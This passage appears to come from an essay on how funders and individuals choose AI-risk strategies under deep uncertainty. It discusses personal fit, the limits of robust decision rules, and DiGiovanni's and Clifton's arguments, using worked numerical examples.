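The case for keeping options open is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, as when a company releases a model for anyone to download. If two choices look about equally good today, it is reasonable to take the reversible one. This rule does not always favour delay, because a year without a treaty may also remove an option for good.

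### Choosing by personal fit

Individuals face a different version of the problem because they usually have one career and cannot split it the way a funder splits money across many small grants. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes Karnofsky's usual advice, which is to collect several options that could each plausibly have the most impact and then "go with personal fit", including how much energy they feel for the work.

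Choosing by personal fit makes sense for someone who believes the options are worth about the same on average, because people know much more about their own abilities than about which strategy will matter most. If someone would get twice as much done in policy as in technical research, and has no reason to expect more impact per unit of work from either, policy has twice the expected impact. Choosing by fit also spreads people across strategies without central planning, though a field that recruits mostly programmers will still have many programming projects.

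Personal fit is less helpful when the doubt is about whether the work helps or harms. Someone twice as productive at work that backfires does twice as much harm. On DiGiovanni's view, fit can be a personal reason for choosing between incomparable options, but not an impartial one.

The first step, deciding which options are competitive, therefore needs more care than the second. People can easily include an option because it is well paid or prestigious and then call the attraction "fit". Karnofsky's own choice shows how hard these motives are to separate. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, where he works, because his wife co-founded it. This doesn't make his advice wrong, but people in a similar position would do well to ask someone without a stake to check their list of options.

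### Do robust approaches escape unawareness?

DiGiovanni thinks an impartial altruist cannot use any of the usual "robust" approaches to determine which strategy is better. The last column of the funder's table shows the problem, which is that rules that avoid probabilities still need scores. Slowing development scores 2 against an unlisted danger, but nobody can check that score without knowing what the danger is. If the score were −2, the largest regret of the even split would rise from 2.5 to 4.5, and minimizing the largest regret would again mean searching. The pessimist would also switch from slowing to searching.

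DiGiovanni considers several ways around this. One is to copy strategies that worked in the past despite people's ignorance. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could have guessed that promoting peace and philosophical reflection would do good. DiGiovanni answers that this worked because familiar social and economic forces shaped human welfare over the next two centuries, but the forces that decide the welfare of all beings in the distant future may be completely different.

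Another approach is to prefer strategies supported by simple arguments, since an argument with fewer steps has fewer that could be wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that any particular complicated effect is less likely than a simple one. But there may be a huge number of complicated effects, and he sees no reason to think that they add up to little or cancel out.

People also try to prevent events that would fix the future permanently, such as an AI takeover. DiGiovanni gives an example in which a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from AI rule to rule by good humans, and 1 point to rule by bad humans. If rule by good humans is better than AI rule by only 0.05, and rule by bad humans is worse by 1, the net effect is 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.005. The project then does harm in expectation, even though it shifts ten times as much probability toward good rulers as toward bad ones.

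Finally, an altruist could save money or do research so that wiser people can act later. DiGiovanni replies that even this has side effects. Other donors may follow the example and save money that would have gone to an urgent and valuable project. He admits that such worries may seem like "hand-wringing nitpicks", but thinks this is only because people give too much weight to the effects they intend.

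Like his main argument, these replies are weaker if the goal is only to prevent a catastrophe this century. In answering Tomasik, he grants that the benefits of peace and reflection over two centuries were not that surprising. On that timescale, past experience with treaties, safety engineering and public institutions is relevant but imperfect evidence, because superintelligent AI would be a new kind of force.

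Clifton has suggested that even people who care about all the effects of their actions could set aside those they have no idea how to weigh, and choose on the basis of the rest. A donation to a malaria charity, for example, saves lives soon, and its effects on the distant future give no clear reason for or against it. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for this, but objects that people can group effects in many ways, and different groupings favour different actions. A donor could equally be confident that the donation makes some wonderful distant future slightly less likely, and set aside everything else, including the lives saved.

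Given that objection, Clifton's suggestion needs a rule for grouping effects. Grouping them by how well people understand the mechanism seems much less arbitrary than picking one imagined future, because people can test their understanding of a mechanism, such as how bed nets prevent malaria. The same rule would favour safety projects whose early effects people can observe, and would give much less support to a campaign whose value depends on how a civilisation behaves in a thousand years.
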